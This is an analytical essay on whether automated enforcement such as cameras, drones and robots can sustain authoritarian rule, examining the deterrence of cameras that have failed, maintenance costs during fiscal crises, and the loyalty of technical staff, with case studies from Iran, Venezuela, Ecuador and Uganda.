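British speed cameras offer some evidence that an inactive machine can still influence behaviour. Autoblog (2009) reported that nearly half of 1,000 UK speed cameras were inactive and many of the boxes were empty. Motoring groups wanted them removed, but the government insisted that the sight of the boxes kept speeds down. Leaving broken cameras up remains common. RAC's *Research reveals a significant number of inactive speed cameras* reported that only four of 18 fixed camera sites in Leicestershire were working.

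Oxfordshire's speed cameras stopped operating on 31 July 2010, amid wide publicity, after the county council withdrew £600,000 of funding. The BBC's *Oxfordshire speeding increase after cameras turned off* reported that within days speeding had risen by 88 per cent at one site and 18 per cent at another. Drivers could hardly have learned so quickly from the absence of fines, so the publicity probably mattered most. *Rise in speeding offences leads to return of Oxfordshire cameras* (McDonnell, 2011) reported that after a month the rate of offences at camera sites was 2.9 times what it had been. The cameras came back on 1 April 2011.

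The figures came from the road safety partnership that wanted the cameras back, and the council's leader pointed out that the first figures covered only two of 72 sites over five days. No one compared these cameras with others that had failed without the public knowing. Still, the boxes stood in the same places before and after the announcement, so this is a fairly good test of how much the cameras' effect depends on what drivers believe.

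Unlike speeding drivers, protesters are safer in a crowd, so each person who stops fearing the cameras makes it easier for the next to come out. But a protester who guesses wrong about a camera may go to prison for years, while a driver only pays a fine. Doubt alone may not bring people onto the streets, because someone facing prison might stay away from a camera that has only a one in three chance of working.

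### How failures become known

A government cannot easily hide the failure of a large network. Newspapers reported within weeks that Lahore's cameras had stopped working, and when the automated traffic fines later stopped, thousands of drivers a day could notice. A dictator can censor newspapers, but unpaid contractors still talk, and opponents can paint a slogan under a camera and wait to see whether the police come.

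An enforcement system that malfunctions may attract more attention than one that stops working. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes a system that is 99 per cent accurate and scans a million people, only ten of whom are real threats. It will wrongly flag about 10,000 others. If the software were neglected and its error rate doubled, it would wrongly flag about 20,000, and many of them would find out when the police called.

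Anastasopoulos and Lian use the term "panopticon bluff" for a government's pretence that its surveillance covers everything. The bluff makes people censor themselves well beyond what the state can monitor. But they think this obedience creates a growing hidden risk, because people who only pretend to be loyal may turn against the government once they see the system fail. As evidence, they cite research showing that people become less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. That research concerned people choosing whether to take an algorithm's advice, so it may be weak evidence about fear of the police.

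A simple calculation suggests why one exposed failure could discredit a whole network. Suppose people think that a camera network is either well kept, with 95 per cent of its cameras working, or neglected, with 40 per cent working. They think there is a 90 per cent chance that it is well kept, so they expect about 90 per cent of the cameras to work. Then they learn that one camera, chosen at random, is dead. Their estimate of the chance of neglect rises from 10 to 57 per cent, and they now expect only 64 per cent of the cameras to work. A second dead camera lowers this to 43 per cent.

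If people had expected a fifth of the cameras to be out of order even in a well-kept network, seeing the first dead camera would have raised their estimate of the chance of neglect to only 25 per cent. A government that admits to ordinary breakdowns therefore has less to fear from exposure than one that claims perfect coverage.

But a government can survive after people stop fearing its automated enforcement. Iran installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the hijab rules, but women kept breaking them. In January 2026, the cameras did not stop millions of people from protesting in all 31 provinces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government survived through extreme violence, using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people. It could do this because it still had men who would shoot protesters. A ruler who had replaced most of those men with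 machines would not have that option.

### What the ruler knows

Rulers may be deceived along with everyone else. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that local officials hide bad news when superiors demand stability, and that companies selling surveillance systems overstate their reliability. Automation can make false reports more convincing, since a precise figure on a screen looks more trustworthy than an officer's word. Human forces have the same problem, as in Syria, where officers drew the pay of absent soldiers. A misinformed ruler may refuse a compromise he needs, or put off repairs until he can no longer afford the parts.

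Venezuela's air defences had probably been out of order for years while its leaders boasted of them. President Hugo Chávez announced the purchase of Russian S-300 and Buk missiles in 2009 and said they would make it very difficult for foreign planes to bomb the country. On 3 January 2026 American forces flew into Caracas and captured his successor, Nicolás Maduro. The New York Times, in a report reprinted in the Deccan Herald, found that some Buk components were still in storage, and US officials told the newspaper that the missiles had not been connected to radar.

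The Moscow Times (2026) reports that Venezuela had run short of spare parts and Russian specialists, which US officials said Russia was diverting to its war in Ukraine. Two former US officials suspected that Russia had deliberately let the weapons it had supplied decay to avoid a clash with Washington. If so, Russia may have known more about the state of the ruler's defences than he did.

Working missiles might not have saved Maduro. *The Geopolitics of Maduro's Capture*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Americans used more than 150 aircraft, jamming and radar-homing missiles, and lost no aircraft. The attack also came from a foreign power, whereas protesters would not have tested the air defences at all. The case is more useful for what it suggests about a ruler's knowledge.

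Maduro knew at least part of the truth. In October 2025, CSIS notes, one of his ministers reportedly took a letter to Moscow asking for radars, air defence systems and help repairing fighter jets. That month Maduro boasted publicly of having at least 5,000 portable anti-aircraft missiles. *Un informe de inteligencia revela que Nicolás Maduro ignoró una alerta militar* (Barráez, 2026) describes a leaked intelligence document. According to the document, his defence minister warned on 28 December of a possible American attack and proposed cancelling Christmas leave and reinforcing military units. Maduro replied that intermediaries had assured him there would be no attack. Two of his closest allies added that cancelling leave would alarm the armed forces and might encourage uprisings.

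This account of the meeting comes from a single document, but the allies' argument makes sense for any ruler who depends on looking strong. Inspecting every drone, recalling technicians or begging a supplier for parts can reveal the weakness the ruler wants to hide, so the ruler may put off the checks that would show what needs repair.

### When silence helps the ruler

Whether unnoticed failure protects a ruler depends largely on whether the ruler is better informed than the opposition.

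| What the ruler believes | Opponents think the machines work | Opponents know that many machines are broken |
|---|---|---|
| Many machines are broken | The ruler can bluff, avoid confrontations and repair the most important machines first | The ruler has to bargain or find human enforcers, much as with an unpaid army |
| The machines work | Calm lasts until an emergency or a leak exposes the failures to everyone | Opponents can choose when to act, and the ruler may respond with machines that do not start |

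Hidden failures help a ruler most in a short crisis, when the ruler knows which machines have failed and can repair them before anyone tests them. Hiding failures works better for cameras, which deter people who believe they work, than for armed drones, which eventually have to fly.

In a long crisis, silence about failing machines lets the gap between the fleet's reputation and its actual condition grow. Without repairs, a fleet that everyone believes to be intact could lose more than half its machines in four years. If people then discover its condition, the ruler loses that reputation in a day. Slow decay can therefore end as abruptly as a mutiny, with no warning for a ruler who believed the readiness reports.

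## What a small technical staff costs in a fiscal crisis

Even a ruler who knows exactly which machines have failed needs money to repair them. The case for automation depends on a few thousand well-paid technicians costing less than an army, which they usually do, but wages are only part of the cost of an automated force. In a crisis, the ruler may be able to pay every technician and still be unable to afford the parts, power and software they need.

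### How many people the machines need

The best staffing figures are for large American drones. According to CSIS's *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*, the US Air Force needs about 108 people and four aircraft to keep one Predator or Reaper over a target day and night. Of these people, 49 work at the control centre and 59 at the airfield where the drones take off and land. More than half of the 108 are maintainers. The control centre alone has 10 pilots and 10 sensor operators, because crews have to rest and the Air Force wants one of each in charge of every aircraft at all times.

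Other counts of the staff for the same patrol are higher. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* gives about 170 people, and about 260 for the larger Global Hawk, including some 160 imagery analysts. The roles listed in The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) add up to 212 people, 77 of them in maintenance. The CSIS count of 108 is lower than The Guardian's mainly because it leaves out the people who analyse the video and intercepted signals.

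Contractors make the totals harder to trust. The Guardian notes that some of the analysts may be private contractors, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The private firms tracking terror targets at heart of US drone wars* (2015) found that the US military had hired hundreds of contractors for its drone operations. The Los Angeles Times (2015) reported that contractors also flew two Reaper patrols a day, which the Air Force planned to increase to ten by 2019. The official headcounts that CSIS uses to compare types of aircraft cover only military personnel. A ruler who budgeted from such a headcount would leave out contractors, who can stop work if they aren't paid.

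The only usable ratio of staff to cameras comes from Ecuador, whose national emergency service, ECU 911, also runs a camera network. Security Boulevard's *China is Fueling Surveillance Technology Adoption in Latin America* (2025) reports that the service had more than 4,300 cameras, 16 response centres and 3,000 staff, or about 700 people per thousand cameras. This greatly overstates the staff needed for the cameras, because the same staff also handle emergency calls. But a count based on the service's payroll can also leave out people who watch the screens. Four soldiers began doing so in the port of Manta in June 2024, and the army presumably still paid them.

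Software probably saves more labour in monitoring cameras than in anything else. A city official in Guayaquil, Ecuador's largest city, told Primicias (*Telconet, al borde de una multa por sistema de vigilancia*) that without automated video analysis the city would need thousands of people in huge sheds to watch its 13,000 cameras. The city was leasing the cameras and the analysis together and had paid the supplier nothing.

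Small attack drones of the kind used in Ukraine need a team of three to six, including a pilot, a navigator, a technician and guards, according to Resilience Media. Nobody appears to have published staffing figures for police patrol robots in regular use. On the blog General Robots, a robotics engineer assumes that 20 commercial robots take up a tenth of one person's time, which would mean one full-time manager for 200 robots. This is a guess about machines that do jobs such as cleaning offices and don't face deliberate attack.

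By these ratios, 3,000 people could keep 28 Reapers in the air without analysts, or 14 with them. They could instead form 500 to 1,000 small-drone teams. Neither force could do everything that 100,000 soldiers do, but a ruler who mainly fears unarmed protesters may not need it to.

A ruler may also add machines to the army instead of replacing it. By 2015 the US Air Force's Global Hawk drones were flying more than 32,000 hours a year, but its crewed U-2 spy planes, which do a similar job, flew about as much as before. CSIS found that commanders used the drones to meet demand that the old aircraft had never satisfied. The Irregular Warfare Center cites a statement by Ukraine's commander-in-chief that Russia plans to have 165,000 people in its new Unmanned Systems Force by the end of 2026.

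### A smaller payroll and a larger bill

An invented country has an army of 100,000 soldiers, each paid $3,000 a year, for a total payroll of $300 million. The ruler replaces them with $2 billion worth of machines and 3,000 technicians, each paid $30,000 a year, for a total of $90 million. Parts, energy, software and replacements cost another $300 million a year, or 15 per cent of the machines' value.

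The payroll has fallen by 70 per cent, but the total cost has risen by 30 per cent, to $390 million. Soldiers also need food, fuel and rifles, which the $3,000 does not include. If these cost $900 per soldier, the two forces cost the same. Machines therefore save the most money where soldiers are expensive, but many of the rulers most likely to run out of money have cheap soldiers.

Suppose the money available halves to $195 million. Halving an army's budget would mean dismissing half the soldiers or halving everyone's pay. A ruler with machines can still pay all 3,000 technicians in full, but that leaves $105 million for upkeep, only 35 per cent of what the machines need. The force therefore decays even though nobody has a missed salary to protest about.

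In general, if the ruler has *M* to spend, the staff cost *W* and full upkeep costs *U*, the share of upkeep the ruler can afford is

(*M* − *W*)/*U*.

Cheaper machines lower *U*, but they help in a crisis only if the ruler has kept the money they save. The table uses the same staff and 15 per cent rate.

| Value of the machines | Yearly upkeep | Total with staff | Upkeep covered if $195 million is left | Upkeep covered if the force's usual budget halves |
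|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | $450 million | $540 million | 23% | 40% |
| $2 billion | $300 million | $390 million | 35% | 35% |
| $1 billion | $150 million | $240 million | 70% | 20% |
| $500 million | $75 million | $165 million | All | None |

With $500 million worth of machines, enforcement costs $165 million, so a ruler who still has $195 million can pay for all of it and have $30 million left. But if the ruler budgets only $165 million for enforcement and has committed the savings to roads or palaces, a cut of half may leave $82.5 million, which is less than the technicians alone cost. The cheaper the machines, the larger the share of the budget that goes to wages, and the harder it is to protect the staff from a deep cut.

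### What upkeep really costs

Fifteen per cent is too low for some equipment. The Congressional Budget Office's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* estimates that defending one American base against small drones would take $74 million of equipment, plus $5 million a year for support and repair. The equipment lasts four to five years, so replacing it adds roughly $15 million to $18 million a year. Together, support and replacement come to 27 to 32 per cent of the purchase price a year. At 27 per cent, the invented ruler's $105 million would cover a fifth of the upkeep.

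However, most of that cost is replacement, which a ruler can postpone. Support alone costs about 7 per cent of the purchase price each year, or $135 million for $2 billion worth of machines, and $105 million would pay for more than three-quarters of that. A ruler who buys nothing new can therefore keep paying for most repairs until the machines wear out.

Leaving out replacement costs also makes drones look cheaper than they are. The Congressional Budget Office's *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems* compared the Global Hawk with the P-8, a crewed patrol aircraft. The drone's running costs were 38 per cent lower per flying hour, but the difference shrank to 17 per cent once the purchase price was included, because Global Hawks have shorter expected lives. Acquisition Talk's *CBO compares cost of UAS and manned ISR aircraft* (2021) puts the drone's running costs at about $18,700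 an hour. At that rate, keeping one Global Hawk in the air all year would cost about $164 million, more than half the invented army's payroll, though a ruler watching a city could use something much cheaper.

Small drones cost little to maintain because crews often lose them before they need repairs, but the ruler has to keep buying more. Ukraine used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. At an assumed price of $500 each, they would cost more than $1.2 billion a year. Suppressing protests would take far fewer drones, but suppressing a long rebellion might not.

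Ecuador's accounts show how a government can fund staff and neglect equipment. ECU 911's *Informe Preliminar Rendicion de Cuentas Planta Central 2024* (2025) records running costs of $29.2 million, of which $22.3 million went on staff. The service spent 98.5 per cent of its staff budget but only 76 per cent of its budget for goods and services, and none of its $202,650 budget for long-lasting equipment. In July 2024 its staff had to get a bucket truck from the city of Portoviejo to service 20 cameras. In Tosagua, a smaller town, nobody had yet paid for the data connection at six camera sites.

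These gaps do not necessarily mean that ECU 911 was short of money, since slow purchasing can also leave a budget unspent. They did little visible harm that year, as the service's technology platform was available about 98 per cent of the time. ECU 911's spending on goods and services was also less than 3 per cent of the $240 million Chinese loan that had paid for the original system, far below the invented 15 per cent. But these running costs exclude investment. The *Proforma del Presupuesto General del Estado* (2025), from Ecuador's Ministry of Finance, proposed investing $50 million in ECU 911 in 2026, more than twice its 2024 payroll. A camera network can cost little to run for years and then need a large investment all at once, possibly during a crisis.

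Uganda also had trouble paying for repairs. In 2023 its police asked for an extra 26 billion shillings to maintain their cameras, according to the Parliament of Uganda's *Review implementation of Police CCTV Project* (2023). That is about 4.6 million shillings, or roughly $1,200, for each of the 5,709 cameras they have installed. Legislators objected that some of the cameras did not work.

President Yoweri Museveni later wrote that "at one point, there was no budget to pay" the maintenance company (Entebbe News, *Top officials in police, Internal Affairs under probe in CCTV payment scandal*, 2026). The finance ministry found 31.37 billion shillings, but according to Museveni, officials held up the payment while a middleman demanded kickbacks. He ordered the government to pay the company what it was owed. Even when a ruler decides to fund the machines, the money may not reach the people who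 repair them.

### Paying for parts with weak money

Soldiers may accept newly printed local currency or food, but foreign suppliers of camera sensors and drone motors usually want dollars, which are scarce when exports collapse or foreign lenders stop lending.

The invented ruler can run into this problem without losing any tax revenue. Suppose the budget is 390 million pesos, and 180 million of the 300 million pesos of upkeep is spent on imports. If the peso then loses half its value against the dollar, the same imports cost 360 million pesos. After paying the technicians 90 million and local suppliers 120 million, the ruler has 180 million left, enough for half the imports.

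If the technicians insist on keeping the dollar value of their salaries, their pay doubles to 180 million pesos and the ruler can afford only a quarter of the imports. Printing more pesos to buy dollars would push the peso down further. An army would still cost 300 million pesos, and the soldiers would bear the loss through higher prices. They might eventually mutiny over it, but the ruler would not need extra dollars to pay their wages.

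Ecuador is an exception because it uses the US dollar and cannot print money for soldiers either. But its surveillance system still tied it to foreign suppliers. Autonomia Digital's *The Impact of China’s Digital Security Model in Ecuador* (2026) reports that oil export commitments backed the $240 million loan for the system. Closed technical standards and maintenance conditions left Ecuador with little ability to run the system without the foreign provider. If a country repays such a loan in oil, a fall in the oil price can reduce its revenue and increase the number of barrels it owes.

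A government needs fewer dollars if local firms repair its equipment. After sanctions hit Huawei, the Chinese supplier of its cameras, in 2019, Uganda hired a Ugandan company to maintain them and could pay it in shillings. New equipment is harder to buy in shillings. The police priced the next phase of the network at $62 million, according to UBC's *Uganda Police Seeks $62M for Phase III of National CCTV Expansion* (2025).

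Suppliers can raise prices even for a rich government. Severini (2026), in *War by Other Means*, describes how SpaceX and the Pentagon haggled during the recent Iran war over the subscription used to control drones, and the cost of each drone doubled, which the Pentagon could afford. Severini adds that private firms can outbid governments for highly skilled workers, so $30,000 may not be enough to hire a good technician, even before any extra pay for loyalty.

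### Could machines do the repairs?

If robots repaired the other machines, the ruler would need fewer technicians. Forethought cites Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) for the estimate that humanoid robots would cost $18 an hour at first and under $1 eventually. A $100,000 robot that works non-stop for three years costs about $3.80 an hour. Maintenance at a third of the purchase price each year roughly doubles that, electricity adds 3 cents, and running the AI adds as much as $10.

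To get below $1 an hour, Todd assumes that the cost of the AI becomes negligible and that production grows a thousandfold, which would cut the price of a robot to about $10,000. Todd expects AI to become about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, the AI's cost would fall from $10 an hour to little more than $1 by late 2026, and a $100,000 robot would cost about $9 an hour, mostly for hardware. The investment bank William Blair is more cautious about the final price and expects running costs to fall below $10 an hour by the early 2030s.

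In the invented example, each technician works 2,000 hours a year and costs $15 an hour. The whole staff works 6 million hours, which costs $90 million. Robots that could do the same work at the same speed would cost $108 million at $18 an hour, $54 million at $9 and $6 million at $1.

Dexterity is still a bigger obstacle than price to using robots for repairs. In January 2025 Todd wrote that robots "barely have the dexterity of a toddler", though they were improving fast. A sceptic in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects 10 to 20 years between a working humanoid prototype and 100 million or more affordable, easily repaired robots. A ruler would need only a few thousand, which could arrive much sooner. But the machines that the robots repair may also have to change. CSIS suggests that robots could do some routine servicing, and warns that engineers may have to design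 aircraft for this.

Ukraine has more experience than almost anyone in keeping robots running, and it still relies on people to repair them. Its industry delivered 15,000 ground robots to front-line units in 2025, up from 2,000 in 2024, according to an article by Jorge Rivero for the Modern War Institute. Workshops of 10 to 12 people inside Ukrainian brigades' drone battalions make some replacement parts and can repair machines within hours. Rivero recommends a repair vehicle developed in Lithuania, which costs about $36,000 and carries two technicians, a 3D printer and welding equipment.

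Rivero proposes adding small maintenance robots to such workshops, but gives no example of an army that uses them. He warns that without workshops close to the front, even the best robots become disposable and units soon run out of them. A ruler using robots against protesters would find it easier than Ukraine does to keep them repaired, because the workshops would rarely be shelled.

Automation has made more progress with operators. RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a 2026 commentary from a British defence think tank, argues that one person could supervise several drones while software handles navigation and coordination. Most cheap drones still have one operator each. Automating operators' work would reduce staff less for large drones, because most of their staff are maintainers. CSIS notes that automatic take-off and landing would remove the need for pilots and sensor operators at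 the airfield, but these are only six of the 108 people on a Reaper patrol.

AI could also help less skilled people do the repairs. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that AI will direct human workers before fully autonomous robot factories arrive, because this requires only better AI, not better robot hands. Suppose the ruler replaced 2,000 of the 3,000 technicians with workers who earned $6,000 and followed an AI's instructions. The payroll would fall from $90 million to $42 million. With $195 million to spend, the ruler could then cover 51 per cent of the upkeep instead of 35 per cent, and could more easily replace most of the staff if they left.

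But saving on labour would not close the funding gap. Even if robots did every repair for free, $195 million would cover only 65 per cent of the hypothetical ruler's $300 million of upkeep, and the repair robots would need parts too.

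## Whether technical staff would stay loyal

A ruler who can afford a few thousand technicians still needs them to turn up and work. High pay and close supervision may ensure this in ordinary times. They work less well when the government looks likely to fall, because a good job is valuable mostly for its future pay, and few people trust the promises of a government they expect to lose power. Iran's oil workers and air force technicians were fairly well paid, yet both helped bring down the Shah in 1978 and 1979.

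### Buying the loyalty of a few

In the invented example, giving each of the 3,000 technicians a $6,000 raise would cost $18 million a year. The same raise for 100,000 soldiers would cost $600 million. A small staff is also easier to screen and watch.

Pay can deter disloyalty even if the staff dislike the ruler. Economists use the term *efficiency wage* for pay that an employer sets above the going rate so that workers have something to lose. Suppose a technician earns *w* a year, could earn *a* elsewhere and expects the job to last *H* years. Selling access codes to the ruler's opponents would bring in *G*, and the ruler would discover the sale and dismiss the technician with probability *q*. Staying honest pays if

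*q* × *H* × (*w* − *a*) ≥ *G*.

If *G* is $40,000, *q* is one half and *H* is 10, the ruler has to pay $8,000 a year more than other employers. If other employers pay $20,000, the technicians' $30,000 salary in the invented example is enough. If the ruler catches only a quarter of offenders, the salary has to rise to $36,000. A ruler can therefore pay less by watching more closely. But a guard who is not an engineer may be unable to tell a deliberate fault from an honest mistake, so *q* may be lowest for the people who could do the most damage.

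Selectorate theory, which Roff used to explain the appeal of autonomous weapons, gives another reason to expect loyalty. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors argue that a ruler can pay supporters less when he needs few of them and many others could replace them. A rival can offer the ruler's supporters everything in the treasury for one year, but a rival who wins will pick a new coalition that may not include the people who switched sides.

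Zeilberger (2024), in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, restates this as a condition that a ruler must meet to survive. If a ruler needs *W* supporters and can choose them from *S* people, each supporter has a chance of *W*/*S* of keeping a place under the rival. In a simplified version that counts only cash rewards, the share of revenue that the ruler must hand over is

1 / [1 + (*δ*/(1 − *δ*)) × (1 − *W*/*S*)],

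where *δ* is the value today of a dollar due next year. With *δ* at 0.9 and a hundred candidates for every place, the ruler can keep about 90 per cent of the revenue.

### Few, but hard to replace

The ruler needs few technicians, but few other people can do their work. If the ruler can choose only from people qualified for the job, their scarcity removes most of the saving from needing so few.

| People qualified for 3,000 posts | Share of revenue needed when *δ* is 0.9 | Share needed when *δ* is 0.5 |
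|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 10% | 50% |
| 6,000 | 18% | 67% |
| 3,300 | 55% | 92% |
| 3,000 | 100% | 100% |

These shares overstate what technicians could demand, because the theory is about supporters who can hand power to a rival, and someone who repairs cameras usually can't. But the shares do show why a small staff can still be expensive. The last column also shows how much more a ruler must pay supporters if they stop caring about next year's pay.

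After 1979, Iran's new rulers repeatedly purged the armed forces they had inherited from the Shah, but they found technical staff hard to replace. *The Iranian Military Under the Islamic Republic* (Schahgaldian, 1987), based largely on interviews with former Iranian officers, found that the air force, navy and army aviation had suffered large losses and that the government had little ability to train new specialists. Many officers who had trained under the Shah kept their posts, particularly in the technical branches. Under President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, more than 25 years after the revolution, the air force was still struggling to replace experienced technicians who retired. According to the Washington Institute, it had not built the training system it needed and was pooling its remaining technicians in central task forces.

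Staff with scarce skills can demand more pay by threatening to stop work, but the strength of the threat depends on how hard they are to do without. A ruler can ignore one repairer out of 3,000. But suppose ten engineers run the central server, replacing them would take six months, and losing the server for that long would cost the ruler $20 million. Acting together, they could demand up to $2 million each.

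Technical staff who threaten to stop work have less leverage if the machines can run unattended for longer than it takes to train replacements. A camera fleet that decays over several years should leave enough time to train new people to repair it, but a server that needs attention every week does not. The ruler is therefore more vulnerable to hold-up by the few people who run shared systems than by the larger number who repair individual machines.

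### What a crisis does to a promise

A technician will stay loyal for money if

*w* + *pF* ≥ *X*.

Here *w* is this year's pay, *F* is the value of future employment with the ruler, *p* is the chance that the ruler survives to provide it, and *X* is the best outside offer, which might come from a private company, a foreign state or the ruler's opponents.

Suppose each technician earns $30,000 this year and expects $270,000 over the following nine. The ruler's opponents offer ten years' work at $20,000 a year, but can deliver it only if they win. A foreign state offers a package worth $120,000 whoever wins.

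| Chance that the ruler survives | Value of staying | Value of the opponents' offer | Value of the foreign offer | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $273,000 | $20,000 | $120,000 | Stay |
| 50% | $165,000 | $100,000 | $120,000 | Stay |
| 30% | $111,000 | $140,000 | $120,000 | Help the opponents |

In this example, the technicians change sides even though everyone has been paid on time and the opponents never raise their offer. They do so because the same bad news makes the ruler's promise less credible and the opponents' promise more credible. To keep them when the chance of survival is 30 per cent, the ruler would have to pay each another $29,000 immediately, which would raise the year's payroll to $177 million. If the ruler had $195 million left, as in the earlier example, this would leave enough for only 6 per cent of the machines' upkeep.

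Technicians may also doubt that they will keep their jobs even if the ruler survives. In Bueno de Mesquita's original model, a ruler's supporters are sure to keep their positions while he stays in power. Zeilberger points out that rulers often purge their supporters, and shows that if supporters are as unsure of their future under the ruler as under a rival, the ruler has to match the rival's full offer. A ruler who responds to a crisis by arresting suspect engineers may therefore have to pay the others more.

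Fear of the other side can keep technicians loyal even when pay does not. Engineers whose software was used to imprison protesters may expect to be jailed if the protesters win. But a new government will want working cameras and power stations, so it has a reason to forgive the people who can run them. Paine's argument that competent armies have good prospects under the next government may apply even more strongly to competent technicians.

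A small group can also agree on a strike more easily than a large one. Ten engineers who share an office can find out in an afternoon whether the others would stop work, and each knows that the strike may fail without them. A small group can also keep a secret more easily. If each conspirator has a 2 per cent chance of informing, a group of ten has an 82 per cent chance of keeping the plot secret, while a group of 300 has about a 0.2 per cent chance.

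A coup plot in Iran in July 1980 illustrates the difficulty for larger groups. Its organisers had recruited about 300 military personnel by that March. They divided the recruits into cells in which most members knew only a few others, and had two intelligence officers check recruits' personnel files. The government still found out, and arrested many of the paratroopers as they arrived at the air base where the coup was to begin. Gasiorowski (2002, *The Nuzhih Plot and Iranian Politics*) could not establish how the government had learned of the plan.

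### Iran's oil workers

Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, the Shah of Iran, had healthy oil revenues when mass protests against him began in January 1978. Iran is therefore a test of whether skilled workers stay loyal to a threatened government, rather than of what they do when their wages stop. Although the oil workers did not run enforcement machines, the army needed their fuel and the treasury their exports.

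Iran's oil workers numbered about 81,000, or 2.3 per cent of the workforce, excluding those who worked for subcontractors. They produced five to six million barrels a day, according to Jafari in *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil*. Jafari also argues in *Reasons to Revolt* (2014) that they knew how much they could disrupt.

Oil workers earned more than most other Iranian workers. The philosopher Michel Foucault, who visited the Abadan refinery in November 1978, thought that they wanted political change and had little reason to complain about pay. *Oil, labour and revolution in Iran* (Jafari, 2018), which draws on police reports, workers' publications and interviews with 20 oil workers, describes economic grievances as well. Unskilled workers received only the minimum wage, and contract workers lacked job security. Rents had risen so fast that housing took nearly 30 per cent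 of an urban working household's budget in 1976, up from 19 per cent in 1971. Manual workers resented the privileges of office staff, who in turn resented foreigners with higher salaries and better posts. The secret police, SAVAK, controlled the unions.

The strikes began at the Tehran refinery on 8 September 1978, with a demand for cheap housing. They had died down by early October after officials made concessions, so at first the government could still end strikes with material concessions. On 16 October workers at Abadan began a sit-in, and by the end of the month they were circulating a list of 27 demands. It included a 70 per cent increase in basic pay and better food rations, but also an end to martial law and the release of political prisoners.

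Some older manual workers wanted to concentrate on pay, while more militant workers did not want a settlement. One of the strike's leaders later told Jafari that when they presented the results of negotiations to the workers, they hoped the workers would refuse. People who took part in a successful revolution may remember themselves as more political than they were, but the demands from the time also show the strikes becoming political.

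A few people could stop the work of many. A supervisor travelled to one production unit to persuade its workers to strike, but they refused, partly because office staff had not supported their earlier strikes. This unit and two others sent their oil to the city of Ahwaz through a single pipeline, so the supervisor and some colleagues closed its valve.

The army occupied the oil installations in early November, and most workers had returned by the 19th. They went on strike again on 2 December, with mainly political demands. At the Gachsaran and Aghajari fields, troops forced workers to stay on the job at bayonet point, but these workers had also joined the strike by the end of the second week of December. When officials threatened to dismiss strikers, more than 6,000 workers resigned. An efficiency wage works only if workers fear dismissal, and by then many evidently did not.

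The strikers also received money from the Shah's religious opponents, who raised it from merchants in the bazaar, according to a former oil worker whom Jafari quotes. This outside offer was in cash and did not depend on the revolution succeeding.

By early January 1979 Iran was producing only about a quarter of the fuel it needed at home, and the army and ministries were running short of it. The strikes had also cut off much of the Shah's export revenue. Skilled workers in the industry that funds the government can therefore cause a fiscal crisis as well as respond to one.

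### The air force technicians

The Shah had already done much of what might keep staff loyal. He gave senior officers material privileges and decided their promotions himself. Schahgaldian describes three security and intelligence agencies that watched the country and reported on one another. These measures helped to prevent a coup, but they left the commanders unable to act together or without the Shah's orders. They also did little for the people who maintained his aircraft.

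Iran's *homafaran* were technical staff, civilians on contract who wore uniform and ranked between officers and sergeants. *Khomeini's Incorporation of the Iranian Military* (Roberts, 1996) describes them as well paid but little respected. Officers and enlisted men treated them as outsiders. The armed forces also made them stay after their contracts expired, although they could have earned much more in private industry.

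This last grievance explains why good pay did not make the technicians loyal. Their pay was high by military standards but lower than what they could have earned outside, so *w* − *a* was negative and they would have been better off dismissed. Forcing them to stay kept the aircraft flying for a time but gave them a reason to want a different government.

The Shah left Iran on 16 January 1979, and the Islamic opposition's leader, Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, returned from exile on 1 February. A week later air force personnel, homafaran among them, publicly saluted him. This was three days before the monarchy fell, and later governments made the salute an annual ceremony, according to *The Air Force Salutes Their Leader*.

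Soldiers then fired on technicians who were demonstrating for Khomeini at the Farahabad air base in Tehran. Schahgaldian dates the first shooting to 9 February, while Roberts dates the clash to the 10th and gives estimates of 20 to 70 deaths. The Imperial Guard, the Shah's best-trained force, attacked the technicians with tanks and helicopters. Officers, air force cadets and armed civilians came to help the technicians, and a badly planned assault failed to drive them out. The fighting spread through Tehran. On 11 February the army declared itself neutral and recalled its troops to barracks, and the government of Shapour Bakhtiar, the Shah's last prime minister, collapsed.

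Roberts quotes a judgment that the homafaran were "singly the most important unit" the revolutionaries won over, and they may well have determined when and how the army collapsed. But an estimated 60 per cent of all armed forces personnel also deserted in late 1978 and early 1979, according to Gasiorowski. The Shah had by then been abroad for more than three weeks, so *p* in the loyalty condition was close to zero for everyone, whatever they earned. Iran therefore shows that good pay does not guarantee technicians' loyalty, but it does not show that technicians are less loyal than soldiers.

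### Guards who stayed

The Imperial Guard fought for the government after the Shah had gone, while much of the rest of the army was dissolving. This privileged unit stayed loyal through a political collapse, but its members had not lived through a collapse of the state's finances.

Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, is a closer parallel. By the early 1990s its government was printing money so fast that army pay had become almost worthless. In January 1993 traders in the capital, Kinshasa, refused the new five-million-zaire notes in which soldiers had received their wages, and the soldiers rioted. President Mobutu Sese Seko's Special Presidential Division put down the revolt. Its members were better paid than regular soldiers and came largely from Mobutu's own ethnic group. He stayed in power until 1997, when rebels backed by neighbouring countries overthrew him.

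A ruler can therefore keep a small force loyal while money runs out for everyone else. But Mobutu's guards depended on him for more than pay. A successor would have had no use for another man's bodyguards and might have punished them for what they had done. Technicians, by contrast, have skills that the next government will need. A ruler could try to recruit them by family or ethnic group too, but would then have fewer qualified candidates.

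### Withholding power and taking it

Technicians are dangerous to a ruler mainly because they can stop or slow the machines. They can stay at home, work slowly, hide a password or leave a fault unrepaired. An unpaid army can do similar things, but it can also arrest the ruler. The guardianship dilemma implies that replacing soldiers with camera technicians should make a coup less likely, since the technicians have few weapons and no troops to command.

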